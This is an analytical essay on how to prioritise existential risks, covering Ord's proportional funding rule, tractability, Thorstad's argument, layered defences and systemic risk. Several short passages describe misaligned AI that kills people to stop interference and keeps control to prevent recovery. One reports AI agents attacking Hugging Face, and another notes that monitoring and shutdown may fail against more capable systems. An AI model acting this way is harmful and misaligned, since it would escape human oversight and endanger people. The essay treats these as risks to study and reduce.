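In an ideal portfolio, the good done by an extra dollar must be the same for every risk, because otherwise moving a dollar from one risk to another would do more good. If that good is I × T / R, where I is a risk's importance, T its tractability and R the resources allocated to it, then R must be proportional to I × T. If T is the same for every risk, R is proportional to I, which is Ord's rule. If T is unknown, we can use its expected value, so the same rule follows when there is no reason to expect one risk to be more tractable than another.

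In the invented example, A is ten times as large as B and gets ten times as much money, so spending already follows the rule. B's tenfold advantage comes entirely from its greater tractability. If the total were fixed at $220 million, the best division would be $110 million each.

The rule describes the world's total spending, so a single donor shouldn't copy the proportions. Ord suggests donors help bring the world's actual spending closer to the ideal, for example by giving to whichever risk is furthest below its proper share. He thinks an individual or small group will usually do best by concentrating on one risk. For people choosing a career, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* adds a fourth criterion, personal fit, since a talented virologist may achieve more by working on pandemics than on risks from AI.

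### The Red Team's objections

In 2022 four readers spent seven weeks looking for weaknesses in Ord's chapter on comparing risks. They were taking part in the Red Team Challenge, an exercise in criticising influential work, and collected many of their questions in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*. They thought his mathematics of combined risks was sound, but had three main complaints about how he set priorities:

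- Ord estimates the size of each risk in detail but says very little about tractability.
- He states the rule of proportion without proving it.
- He suggests several other considerations but no method for combining them.

They also doubted that money is a good measure of neglectedness. Two pandemic projects might each cost $1 million and achieve very different things, yet both would make pandemics look less neglected by the same amount.

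The complaint about proof is the easiest to answer. Ord credits the rule to Cotton-Barratt, and the Red Team traced it to an essay where it is only a conjecture. Cotton-Barratt guesses there that researchers who know how valuable each problem is, but not how hard, should work on all the problems at once, in proportion to their benefits. The essay cites other work for the justification.

Cotton-Barratt supplies most of it in a companion essay on a single problem of unknown difficulty. An extra dollar there is worth k × B ÷ z, where B is the benefit of a solution, z is total spending so far and k measures tractability. At the best level of spending, this equals the interest the dollar could have earned, i, so:

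z = k × B ÷ i

If problems have the same k, total spending on each should therefore be proportional to its benefits. Ord's book leaves out this argument, but that doesn't make the rule wrong.

The rule depends on diminishing returns. If every dollar removed the same amount of risk however much people had already spent, it would be best to put all the money into the most cost-effective risk until nothing more could be done about it. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away rubbish, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount removed.

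### How much can tractability differ?

Ord leaves out tractability, and the best defence of this is that tractability usually varies less than the other two criteria. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) suggests that doubling resources might solve 10–100% of an easy problem and an extra 1% of a hard one. Existential risks differ far more in size. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is 100,000 times his estimate of the risk from asteroids.

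*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* explains why the range might be so narrow. Suppose one doubling of effort gives a typical problem a 10% chance of being solved. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable, and few important problems are that easy. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to have even a 10% chance, and most solvable problems are probably easier than that.

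Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar conclusion with this formula:

k = p ÷ ln(y ÷ z)

Here p is the chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches y. If there is a 50% chance of success within 1,000 times the spending so far, k is about 0.072. If the same chance requires a million times the spending so far, k is about 0.036. Tractability therefore only halves when the required spending is 1,000 times larger.

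Both arguments assume we don't know how hard a problem is, and both have exceptions. A solution may be impossible, as with a perpetual motion machine, or nobody may know how to begin. Severe neglect can also be a warning sign. One reader who had studied adaptation to extreme heat could find no organisations working on it, so there was nowhere to donate.

Even if tractability varies within a narrow range, researchers can ignore it only when two risks differ greatly in size, as AI and asteroids do. Ord's estimate for AI is only three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, so if the two are equally neglected and work on pandemics is more than three times as tractable, the next dollar should go to pandemics. The Red Team thought this sort of difference was plausible. Scientists understand disease fairly well, and many of the remaining obstacles are engineering and policy problems, whereas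 people still disagree about how an AI catastrophe would unfold.

On tractability, Ord suggests in an endnote that it might take about the same effort to change the odds of any risk by a given factor. Halving the odds of a 50% risk reduces it to 33%, a fall of 17 percentage points. The same change reduces a 1% risk by only half a point and a 99% risk by about one point. On this view, the best opportunities are risks that are neither very unlikely nor almost certain.

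### Is alignment tractable?

Some people doubt that there is a good plan for aligning advanced AI. A commenter on the tractability post estimated that 20 researchers working part-time for five years would already have put in 100,000 hours, and noted that the field still had no agreed solution. Another quoted the view at MIRI that nobody had a promising approach to the core of the problem. These comments date from 2022 or soon after, when far fewer people worked on alignment and AI systems could do little of the research.

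Years of work without a solution are evidence that a problem is hard, but people disagree about how strong that evidence is. Commenters on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* imagined a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. One thought the chance of success in the next 100 hours would usually still be above 1%, because the student might find some trick. Another thought it could reasonably be lower if the student had tried every method they knew and couldn't learn new ones.

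A field of researchers can keep learning new methods, so it is less likely than the student to get completely stuck. But the commenter who counted the hours also pointed out two reasons to expect slow progress: nobody had yet stated the alignment problem precisely, and researchers had needed to build a new field instead of relying on existing tools.

On AI policy, another commenter cited Luke Muehlhauser, who has worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, as saying that almost all the interventions he looked into were as likely to do harm as good. If so, doubling the money for this work might achieve little on average, even if each project had a large effect, and funders would first need to find out which projects help.

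None of these arguments shows what share of existential risk a doubling of effort would remove, which is required to apply the formula. AI systems that can do alignment research might raise that share, but they could also make alignment less neglected. If they soon do most of the research, an extra human researcher may add less than before, except on the parts that AI systems do badly. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether alignment is more tractable than preventing engineered pandemics.

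### Soon, sudden or sharp

Ord suggests giving extra weight to risks with any of three features:

- A soon risk could strike in the near future. People will have more time and resources to deal with later ones.
- A sudden risk unfolds quickly, which leaves little time to respond once it begins.
- A sharp risk is unlikely to give a warning in the form of a smaller catastrophe first.

The Red Team imagined two people using these ideas to reach different conclusions. One puts AI first because its probability is highest and it might give no warning. The other puts nuclear war first because it could happen sooner and would leave humanity more vulnerable to other dangers. Without a rule for combining the considerations, each can stress the ones that favour the risk they already cared about. An industry could do the same to draw attention away from its own risks.

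A good reply is that the three features all affect one quantity, the good an extra dollar does now. They matter mainly because they change how much other people will do before it is too late. If a small pandemic is likely to come before a very large one, governments will probably spend more after the small one. If a danger comes without warning, today's small group of researchers may have to do nearly everything.

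Suppose two risks are equally large and equally tractable. By the time each one might strike, the world will have spent $10 billion on the first, because of an early warning, and $1 billion on the second. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar does about ten times as much good on the second risk, even if current spending on the two is the same. Suddenness and sharpness therefore enter the formula as forecasts of how neglected a risk will be. Nuclear war's contribution to total risk already includes the harm it does by making other risks worse.

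The two people might still disagree about how governments would respond to a warning, but their disagreement would be about a specific question. They would also be less likely to count the same advantage twice. Someone who has already lowered their estimate of the risk from pandemics because governments will respond to early outbreaks shouldn't lower it again because pandemics are less sharp.

Acting early can also waste effort, because people may misjudge a distant danger. For more distant risks, Ord therefore favours building knowledge and training people over more direct work. A network of experienced researchers can change course when the danger becomes clearer, but a safeguard designed for the wrong technology may be useless.

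### When importance is more than probability

Ord usually measures the importance of an existential risk by how much it adds to the total probability of existential catastrophe. This works only if all existential catastrophes are about equally bad. By Greaves's definition, an event that destroys 90% of the value extinction would destroy may already count as one. Such an event is nearly as bad as extinction, so treating the two as equally bad makes little difference.

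Some futures might be worse than extinction, though. The Red Team mentions that misaligned AI systems might exploit enormous numbers of digital beings able to suffer. Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction 0, and a permanent and extremely cruel dictatorship −100. Compared with the good future, the dictatorship is a loss of 200 and extinction a loss of 100, so a 1% chance of the dictatorship is as important as a 2% chance of extinction. Someone who ranks risks by probability alone would give the dictatorship half the weight it deserves relative to extinction.

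People who care mainly about the present generation would want other changes. For them, each death in a nuclear war that killed a billion people would matter almost as much as each death in one that killed everyone, and the loss of humanity's long-run potential would add little.

### Thorstad's argument about later risk

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad makes a more general objection. He argues that a high level of existential risk usually lowers the value of reducing that risk, because if humanity survives this century it will probably be destroyed in a later one. Many people think the opposite, that high risk makes reducing it extremely valuable.

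His simplest model assumes that every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future after this point is:

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999. Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f but can't affect later centuries. The chance of extinction falls by f × r, and surviving the century is worth v ÷ r in total, so the benefit is:

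f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The value of reducing a risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk, and neither can be worth more than one century of human life. But lowering the risk by a fixed amount, such as one percentage point, is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2% as when it is 20%.

The multiplication that Elga and colleagues described also applies across time. Humanity must survive the risks of later centuries too, and the larger those risks are, the less it helps to remove this century's risk.

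Assuming that future centuries will be more valuable than this one raises the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. If a century's value grows in proportion to its distance from today, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half as much as this century. If all centuries are equally valuable, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth about five-ninths as much as this century.

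Thorstad finds one assumption that could restore the enormous value, which is that humanity is living through a short "time of perils" and will be very safe afterwards. Using a risk of 20% a century during the perils, he calculates what a one-tenth cut in this century's risk would be worth, in centuries like this one:

| Risk per century after the perils | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
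|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

His conclusion depends on the claim that there is no good reason to expect the case in the lower left of this table. He considers three arguments that the perils will end soon, and finds each one too weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser. Better cooperation might lead countries to care about the whole world's safety, but this would make a country with 5% of the world's population give the danger at most 20 times its present weight, and ending the perils would take a far larger change.

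Leopold Aschenbrenner makes another argument, using an economic model that predicts richer societies will spend more on safety and less on extra consumption. Thorstad replies that the largest dangers come from new technology, whereas in the model they come from consumption. The model also assumes that societies divide their spending in the best possible way, which they have not done so far.

The remaining argument is that people will settle other planets. Doing so would protect them well against asteroids, but Ord and many others think most of the risk comes from AI and engineered diseases, which could probably reach people on Mars too.

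Supporters of work on existential risk can reply that their case needs only some chance that the perils will end soon. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the most favourable case in the table, worth 160 centuries, and counts the other 90% as worthless. The expected value is still 16 centuries. So Thorstad's doubts about each argument reduce the value much less than proof that the perils will continue would. He could answer that the chance is far below 10%, and the main disagreement is over the size of that chance.

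AI could end the perils. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote but sets it aside as too large a subject for the paper. An aligned and very capable system might help people detect new diseases or help countries keep agreements. If so, solving alignment would reduce later risks as well as this century's, and would deserve more priority than an equal reduction in the risk from asteroids. But a single system powerful enough to manage every danger could give whoever controlled it lasting, unchecked power.

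Shulman and Thornley give another reply in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They argue that, even ignoring the distant future, ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports doing more against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, because these could kill so many people alive now. Thorstad accepts that such work may be very valuable for this reason, and denies only that high risk makes it astronomically valuable.

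His argument matters most for choosing between existential risk and causes such as global poverty. It matters less for choosing among existential risks, because danger in later centuries reduces the value of preventing an AI takeover and an extinction-level pandemic by the same proportion. But it favours work with lasting effects. A treaty that kept a risk low for 500 years would be worth more than one that reduced it by the same amount only until 2100.

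### Is preventing extinction uniquely valuable?

Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden published a different challenge in 2025. The philosopher Derek Parfit had thought that the difference between a war that killed 99% of people and one that killed everyone was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. Many people conclude that preventing extinction is the best way to protect those generations.

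Alexandrie and Eden accept that every good life counts equally, whenever someone lives it. They question the assumption that the population would recover after a smaller catastrophe. To compare catastrophes, they use what they call the long-term value ratio:

Proportion of lives lost in the long run ÷ proportion of lives lost in the short run

Extinction has a ratio of exactly 1, because it takes all present and future lives. A smaller catastrophe has a ratio below 1 if the population eventually recovers, but its ratio can be 1 or higher if the population never does.

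The ratio can guide spending if governments already divide their money so that an extra dollar saves the same expected number of present lives whichever risk it goes to. A donor who cares about future generations should then choose the risk with the highest ratio, since no risk offers a cheaper way to save people now.

The argument depends most on how many children people have after a disaster. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the factories, buildings and other capital, each survivor has as much capital to work with as before, so wages stay about the same. In standard economic models, parents decide how many children to have based on their own income and wealth, not the size of the whole economy. Survivors therefore have as many children as they would have had without the war, and every later generation is half as large as it would otherwise have been. The long-term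 value ratio is 1, the same as for extinction.

Disasters that kill people but leave capital intact are harder to assess, and Alexandrie and Eden compare three models:

- If social norms decide family size, the loss is permanent and the ratio is 1.
- If scarce natural resources limit the population, survivors have more resources each and the population recovers. But then permanently expanding those resources would also raise the population forever, so saving lives need not be the best intervention.
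- If parents weigh children against other uses of their time, higher wages after a disaster could lead them to have fewer children. In one calibration, the ratio peaks at just under 2.4 for a disaster that kills about 35% of people.

They also construct an intervention to show that alternatives could exist. It saves a life with malaria nets for about $5,000 and adds about $40,000 of capital so that wages don't fall. By their calculation, $100 spent this way would produce about 275 billion future lives, more than 1,000 times a published estimate for biosecurity. They warn against taking the number literally because it assumes the same model of family size will hold for the entire future.

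That assumption is also the best one to challenge. Greaves and Tarsney note that most effects of present actions become harder to predict further into the future, whereas extinction is plainly permanent. A population that was half as large in 2200 could catch up by 2500 if norms changed or some groups kept having large families. Over thousands of years, even a small tendency to recover would remove most of the loss. However, if natural resources limit population, Alexandrie and Eden can still point to interventions that permanently expand those resources.

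Another weak point is the assumption that governments already spend sensibly on saving present lives. If Shulman and Thornley are right, governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes. There could then be unusually cheap ways to prevent extinction, in which case preventing other disasters would be less cost-effective even at a ratio of 1.

Programmes rarely reduce the risk of only one size of disaster. Better surveillance for new diseases might prevent a mild epidemic, a pandemic that kills a third of humanity, or one that kills everyone. This makes it harder to show either that preventing extinction is uniquely good or that something else is better, because money spent on one purpose often serves the other too.

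Still, if Alexandrie and Eden are even roughly right, the ranking of risks could change. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI about five times the chance that nuclear war had of causing extinction by 2100. But they gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity, and AI only 2.13%. Suppose each of these catastrophes that stops short of extinction kills 20% of people, and the population never makes up the loss. The expected long-run loss is then:

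Nuclear war: 0.074% + (3.926% × 0.2) ≈ 0.86%

AI: 0.38% + (1.75% × 0.2) = 0.73%

Nuclear war now ranks slightly ahead of AI. If the population recovers completely, only the extinction figures count, and AI is far ahead again. The order of the two risks can therefore depend on how many children people would have after a disaster, as well as on how likely the disaster is.

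## Should effort go to single risks or to conditions that affect many?

Importance, tractability and neglectedness are easiest to judge for one risk at a time, but some projects would reduce several risks. Targeted interventions address one risk, as alignment research does for misaligned AI and networks that detect new pathogens do for pandemics. Broad interventions address conditions that affect many risks, such as relations between great powers, the quality of institutions, or people's ability to feed themselves after a disaster.

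Many projects fall between targeting a single risk and improving conditions that affect many. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, put research on deflecting asteroids at one end of this range and work on underlying risk factors, such as bad global governance, at the other. Restricting access to dangerous information is somewhere in the middle, because it could prevent many kinds of attack by malicious groups but would not protect against asteroids.

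### When each kind of work does more good

The case for a broad programme is stronger when less of the total risk comes from a single source. Ord's estimates put misaligned AI at about 60% of total existential risk, so cutting every risk by 6% would do about as much good as cutting the risk from AI by 10%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament attributed only about 38% of extinction risk to AI. By their figures, a broad programme would need to cut every risk by only about 3.8% to match the same 10% cut in AI risk.

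Work that addresses several risks is worth little if all of them are small. Growing food with little sunlight could help after a nuclear war, a supervolcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, but by Ord's figures these three risks add up to about 0.11%. Eliminating all three would do about as much good as cutting the risk from AI by just over a hundredth. This comparison slightly understates the value of food research, because Ord's figures leave out nuclear war's role as a risk factor.

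Broad work can also help against human-made dangers nobody has foreseen, which Ord considers as large a risk as engineered pandemics. Nobody can design a targeted programme against an unforeseen danger, but a government that notices problems early and acts on them might cope with one.

Targeted work usually has a shorter causal chain. For a pathogen detection network to help, scientists have to spot a new disease sooner and officials have to act on the warning. Researchers can check both in ordinary outbreaks, for instance by counting the days between the first case and the first alert. A programme to improve relations between the United States and China has to change what officials think of each other, then what their governments do, then how fast companies build AI, and finally how safe the AI is. Even if relations improved, it would be hard to tell whether the programme was responsible.

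Even when the chain is short, a good test may not be possible. Alignment researchers can measure whether a method makes today's models more honest, but they can't yet test it on the far more capable systems they worry about most.

Broad conditions also tend to attract more money, because people care about them for other reasons. Suppose the world spends $100 billion a year on improving institutions and $100 million on a targeted programme. Doubling the first would lower existential risk by 2 percentage points, and doubling the second would lower it by only 0.2 points. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar still reduces the risk 100 times as much in the targeted programme.

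That is an argument against adding to a large general budget, but some parts of broad fields get little funding. Work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, for example, lost a major funder when the MacArthur Foundation withdrew. A donor who wants to reduce the risk of war may find neglected projects there, even though governments spend a great deal on diplomacy.

### Three layers of defence

Most disasters come nowhere near killing everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain this by three layers of defence:

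- Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. People tend to avoid or discourage activities that harm them.
- Response stops a catastrophe from becoming global. Once people see the harm, they can work together to limit it.
- Resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction. People live all over the planet, and some are isolated for months at a time or have several years' worth of food.

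All three have to fail for humanity to die out, so the probability of extinction from a given risk is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe causes extinction.

The table uses invented numbers for an engineered pandemic:

| | Prevention fails (c) | Response fails (g) | Resilience fails (e) | Extinction (p) |
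|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |
| With safer laboratories | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |
| With faster detection | 20% | 5% | 5% | 0.05% |
| With more refuges | 20% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.05% |

Halving any one term halves the product, so comparing cuts in percentage points can mislead. Safer laboratories take 10 points off c and refuges take 2.5 points off e, yet both reduce the product equally. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which term people can halve the most times with a given budget.

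A term close to 1 is usually hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is global almost at once, so g is nearly 1 and there is little anyone can do to lower it. It makes more sense to spend money on finding and deflecting asteroids, or on securing food for the survivors.

When all three layers can do some good, a large budget should usually be split among them, because each gives diminishing returns. Suppose each layer has $1 million, and every doubling of its budget cuts its chance of failure by a fifth. If a funder spends another $9 million on prevention alone, that layer's budget doubles about 3.3 times and the risk falls to 48% of its original level. If the funder instead raises every layer to $4 million, each budget doubles twice, for six doublings in total, and the risk falls to 26%. Concentrating could be better with a much smaller budget, or if one layer improved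 far more easily than the others.

The model covers only extinction, but prevention and response also save lives in the many disasters that don't threaten everyone. Refuges matter only in the worst disasters, so someone who also cares about lives lost in lesser ones has a reason to spend more on prevention and response.

### Pandemics and misaligned AI in the model

An epidemic grows in steps, which gives people several chances to stop it. If cases double every three days, acting 15 days sooner means facing one thirty-second as many cases. This is why early detection is so valuable. A disease with a long incubation period is so dangerous because people can carry it widely before anyone knows it exists.

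Resilience is harder to improve. A disease spread by people may never reach a submarine crew or an isolated community, and a permanently staffed refuge would add another such group. But Nick Beckstead, cited by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, has argued that extra refuges would make only a limited difference because such groups already exist.

For misaligned AI, the later layers of defence may offer little protection. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a system that unexpectedly improves very fast and then kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. If its ability increased in a single leap, people would have few opportunities to respond. The system would also search for any survivors.

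Suppose c is 10%, g is 80% and e is 90%, which gives a 7.2% chance of extinction. Halving any term would reduce this to 3.6%. But halving g would require a response that worked 60% of the time instead of 20%, and halving e would require some people to survive in 55% of cases instead of 10%. If neither improvement is achievable, nearly all the effort should go to prevention, which for this risk means alignment research or not building the system.

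Refuges look even less useful if the aim is to prevent existential catastrophe in general. People might survive underground for decades while AI systems kept control of the world, and humanity would still have lost its potential.

The case for response is stronger if AI improves gradually. Hugging Face cut off the OpenAI agents that attacked it in July 2026, though this didn't stop them elsewhere. Monitoring and emergency shutdown may therefore work against systems of about that ability but fail against much more capable ones.

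### How a risk factor weakens every layer

A broad condition can affect all three terms at once. If hostility between great powers raises each of c, g and e by a fifth, the risk rises by 73%, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1.73. Reducing the hostility would then lower all three terms.

One disaster can also disable the defences against another. The deadliest accident in aviation history was a collision between two planes on a runway. Planes would normally have taxied and taken off on separate routes, but a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes there that it was too crowded for this. A regional war that doesn't itself threaten extinction could similarly block the cooperation needed to stop a pandemic.

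Defences can also interfere with each other. Travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but delay research on a treatment. More global coordination could improve every layer of defence, but it may also make countries depend on each other in ways that let failures spread. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave these interactions out of their calculation. They also leave open whether an extra dollar does more good against a specific risk, a group of risks or an underlying factor.

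### Vulnerability and exposure

Other researchers think the field goes wrong by starting from a list of hazards. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an outside source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is the way the two come into contact. For example, an earthquake is a hazard. A city is vulnerable if its buildings collapse easily, and exposed if it lies in an earthquake zone.

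This breakdown of risk into three parts shows that people can reduce a risk without changing the hazard, for example by strengthening buildings or living somewhere else. Unlike c × g × e, it can't be used for calculation, because Liu, Lauta and Maas give no units for the parts.

Liu and colleagues mainly argue that even a minor shock could cause a catastrophe if society were sufficiently fragile, and historical collapses were often slow and undramatic. They also accept that some hazards would end humanity whatever people did, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable.

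They sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Part of being human | Dependence on a constant supply of food, water and air |
| Something people failed to do | No working defence against asteroids |
| A side effect of something people did | Reliance on a few staple crops, which one plant disease could destroy |
| Something people keep on purpose | Nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false |

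Different risks need different remedies. Asteroid defence mostly needs money, but taking missiles off alert requires persuading a government to give up something it believes deters attack. Liu and colleagues point out that people often accept danger for the sake of other things, as they did when they rebuilt New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina.

They also worry that targeted solutions can create false confidence. A government might fund technical research on AI safety, announce that it has dealt with the problem, and avoid costlier reforms. Humanity could escape a pandemic or a nuclear war and still succumb to social conflict or ecosystem collapse a few decades later.

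This is a good argument against stopping at targeted work, but it gives little help in deciding what to do next, because almost every weakness in society could go in the table. Liu and colleagues accept that their approach makes responses harder to design and brings in all the usual problems of politics. They also accept that attempts to fix a vulnerability could create new risks.

### Cremer and Kemp on the field's methods

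Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made a broader criticism from inside the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk. This approach combines the hope that technology will transform human beings, the view that the best future has the most total wellbeing, and the belief that effects on the distant future should often decide what people do now.

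They object that few people share these values, and that the values affect which outcomes count as catastrophes. Under Bostrom's early definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. They recommend studying the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good.

Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the field's methods bears more directly on the choice between targeted and broad work. They argue that researchers treat a danger as a direct risk when they can tell a complete story of how it would kill everyone, and that this favours speculative dangers such as AI over climate change, where far more data limits what the story can claim. They would instead ask how much each process raises the overall chance of extinction, given the world's existing weaknesses and likely responses.

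Cremer and Kemp also think researchers give up too easily on stopping dangerous technologies. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty banned the hostile use of such methods, and Cremer and Kemp think it held back further research. The example shows that countries sometimes agree to leave a weapon undeveloped, though weather modification may have been easier to give up than AI, which has enormous commercial value.

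Some of this criticism applies less to the field than it once did. Ord's book includes risk factors, and in 2020 Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had already proposed working on resilience and global governance. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that Ord is more moderate than Bostrom, but object that he still prioritises direct risks.

### Response risk

Cremer and Kemp's most useful idea for choosing interventions is "response risk", the danger that an attempt to reduce one risk creates another. They are especially worried about the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a crisis to take emergency powers and then keep them. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions underpin much of the surveillance that followed. The country also gave its president sole authority to order a nuclear attack because it feared a sudden nuclear war.

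The threat of human extinction could justify almost any measure. Suppose a worldwide surveillance system lowered the risk from engineered pandemics by 0.5 percentage points but raised the risk of permanent dictatorship by 0.4. The net benefit would be 0.1 points, and someone who looked only at pandemics would overestimate it fivefold.

Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This doesn't prove that the provisions caused the deaths, because governments that use them more may also be worse at organising relief.

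Response risk is a problem for both kinds of work, but it may be larger for broad work, since reforming global institutions changes who holds power over many matters at once. Cremer and Kemp want more democratic control over which risks people take and which they try to reduce. This might prevent some abuses, although voters in a crisis can also support harsh measures.

### Collapse without one large trigger

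Recent research on systemic risk extends the idea of vulnerability. Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues, in *Global systemic risk*, describe three ways a highly connected world can create danger: separate dangers can make each other worse, a small local shock can spread, and slow stresses can wear down society's ability to cope. Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in *Global systemic stresses*, concentrate on the stresses, which they see as the drivers of "polycrisis", interacting crises that do more harm together than they would separately. Kasirzadeh applies similar thinking to AI with the accumulative hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*.

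Arnscheidt et al. (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, use ladders leaning against a wall to illustrate why connection can be dangerous. If 100 ladders are tied together, each is less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Trade works in a similar way. A country with a bad harvest can buy food abroad, but a failure in a major exporter affects everyone who depends on it. People's reactions can add to the damage, as when governments respond to high food prices by restricting exports, which pushes prices higher.

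A little arithmetic shows how a modest shock could become a disaster. Suppose every unit of damage causes r further units, each of which causes r more, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is:

Total damage = first shock ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose each unit of damage causes r further units. When r is 0.5, the total damage is twice that of the first shock. When r is 0.9, it is ten times as large, and when r is 1 or more, the damage keeps growing until something else stops it. A society could therefore become much more fragile without facing larger shocks. Broad work is attractive because reducing r from 0.9 to 0.8 would halve the total damage from every shock, whatever its cause. But nobody has measured r for the world as a whole, and it would differ between food, finance and electricity.

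Arnscheidt et al. think the world has probably become more vulnerable because countries are more connected, there is less variety in things like crops and institutions, and people depend on technology that no one person fully understands. They accept that these changes have also brought great benefits and protect people against many smaller shocks.

Official bodies have taken up parts of this approach. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report from the UN's disaster risk office on hazards that could escalate into global or existential catastrophes when combined with certain vulnerabilities. *A system under stress*, a 2026 report by Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape for the Global Challenges Foundation, concludes that global risks are reinforcing one another and calls for stronger cooperation and more adaptable global institutions.

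### Where is the path to a permanent loss?

Accounts of systemic stress often explain how a crisis could spread, but give much less explanation of why humanity would never recover. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, distinguish events that could cause extinction directly from chain reactions that lead to a collapse with no recovery. An account of such a chain reaction needs to explain why the collapse would be permanent as well as how the crisis would spread.

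The review *Extinction of the human species* finds that pollution, soil erosion, deforestation and the exhaustion of resources could make civilisation much less resilient, but that a direct link to extinction seems implausible. It describes extinction as "a very high bar" even for several threats in combination. Its author, Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, does not reject systemic research, as he also co-wrote the paper by Arnscheidt et al.

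In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, systemic researchers write a lot about g, the chance that damage becomes global, and much less about e, the chance that global damage becomes existential. But e greatly affects the total risk. If there is a 10% chance of a worldwide collapse this century and a 90% chance of recovering from one, the existential risk from collapse is 1%. With a 99% chance of recovery, it is 0.1%.

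Arnscheidt et al. suggest two ways a collapse might last. Survivors might be unable to industrialise again because earlier generations had used up the easily reached coal and oil. Without modern farming, the population would also shrink and might split into isolated groups, which could die out if they became too small to cooperate effectively. Arnscheidt et al. call any reasoning about life after a collapse speculative, and they don't estimate how likely either outcome is.

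Cremer and Kemp would reply that the account of how AI would cause extinction is also incomplete, and that it is unfair to ask only researchers who study systemic risks for a full path to it. They are right that the same standard should apply to both. But the argument about AI includes a reason why the loss would be permanent. AI systems in control would try to stay in control and prevent recovery, which drought, debt and distrust would not do.

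Another reply is that the most dangerous interactions in a complex world may be impossible to trace in advance. If so, failing to find a path to catastrophe does not prove that we are safe. But it is then also hard to know which vulnerability to fix first, or to notice when a reform has made matters worse.

The stronger argument for broad work treats systemic stress as a risk factor, which can make extinction more likely without causing it directly. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation that handles lesser catastrophes well will have more resources, better coordination and more foresight when a greater danger arrives. This matters most if the worst dangers come from future technologies, as Ord thinks. How much broad work helps then depends on the danger. Stored food would do little against misaligned AI, but enough trust between governments to slow an AI race might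 help a lot.

Systemic thinking can still lead to narrow projects. Arnscheidt et al. recommend looking for "leverage points", places where a small change has a large effect, and they admit that nobody has yet compiled a list covering all the main dangers. One leverage point they suggest is control over the computing power needed to train advanced AI. This is a targeted intervention, and governments can check whether it works by counting chips.

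## How are interventions and research directions chosen?

The value of a project often depends on what comes before and after it, so strategy researchers try to judge whole plans. *Four components of strategy research* describes a strategy as a combination of interventions, coordinated and sequenced to reach a high-level goal. Several recent proposals for slowing AI development set out such a sequence, and some include estimates of what each step would achieve.

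### Combining interventions and putting them in order

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want AI companies to disclose regularly how they use their computing power, with an independent auditor checking the figures. Companies would then shift computing power from research that makes AI more capable to safety research and serving customers. Disclosure has to come early because nobody can enforce a limit on something they can't measure. In one illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its computing power and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%.

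Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so people should use the time to set up something more lasting. The cap would be much less useful without that later step.

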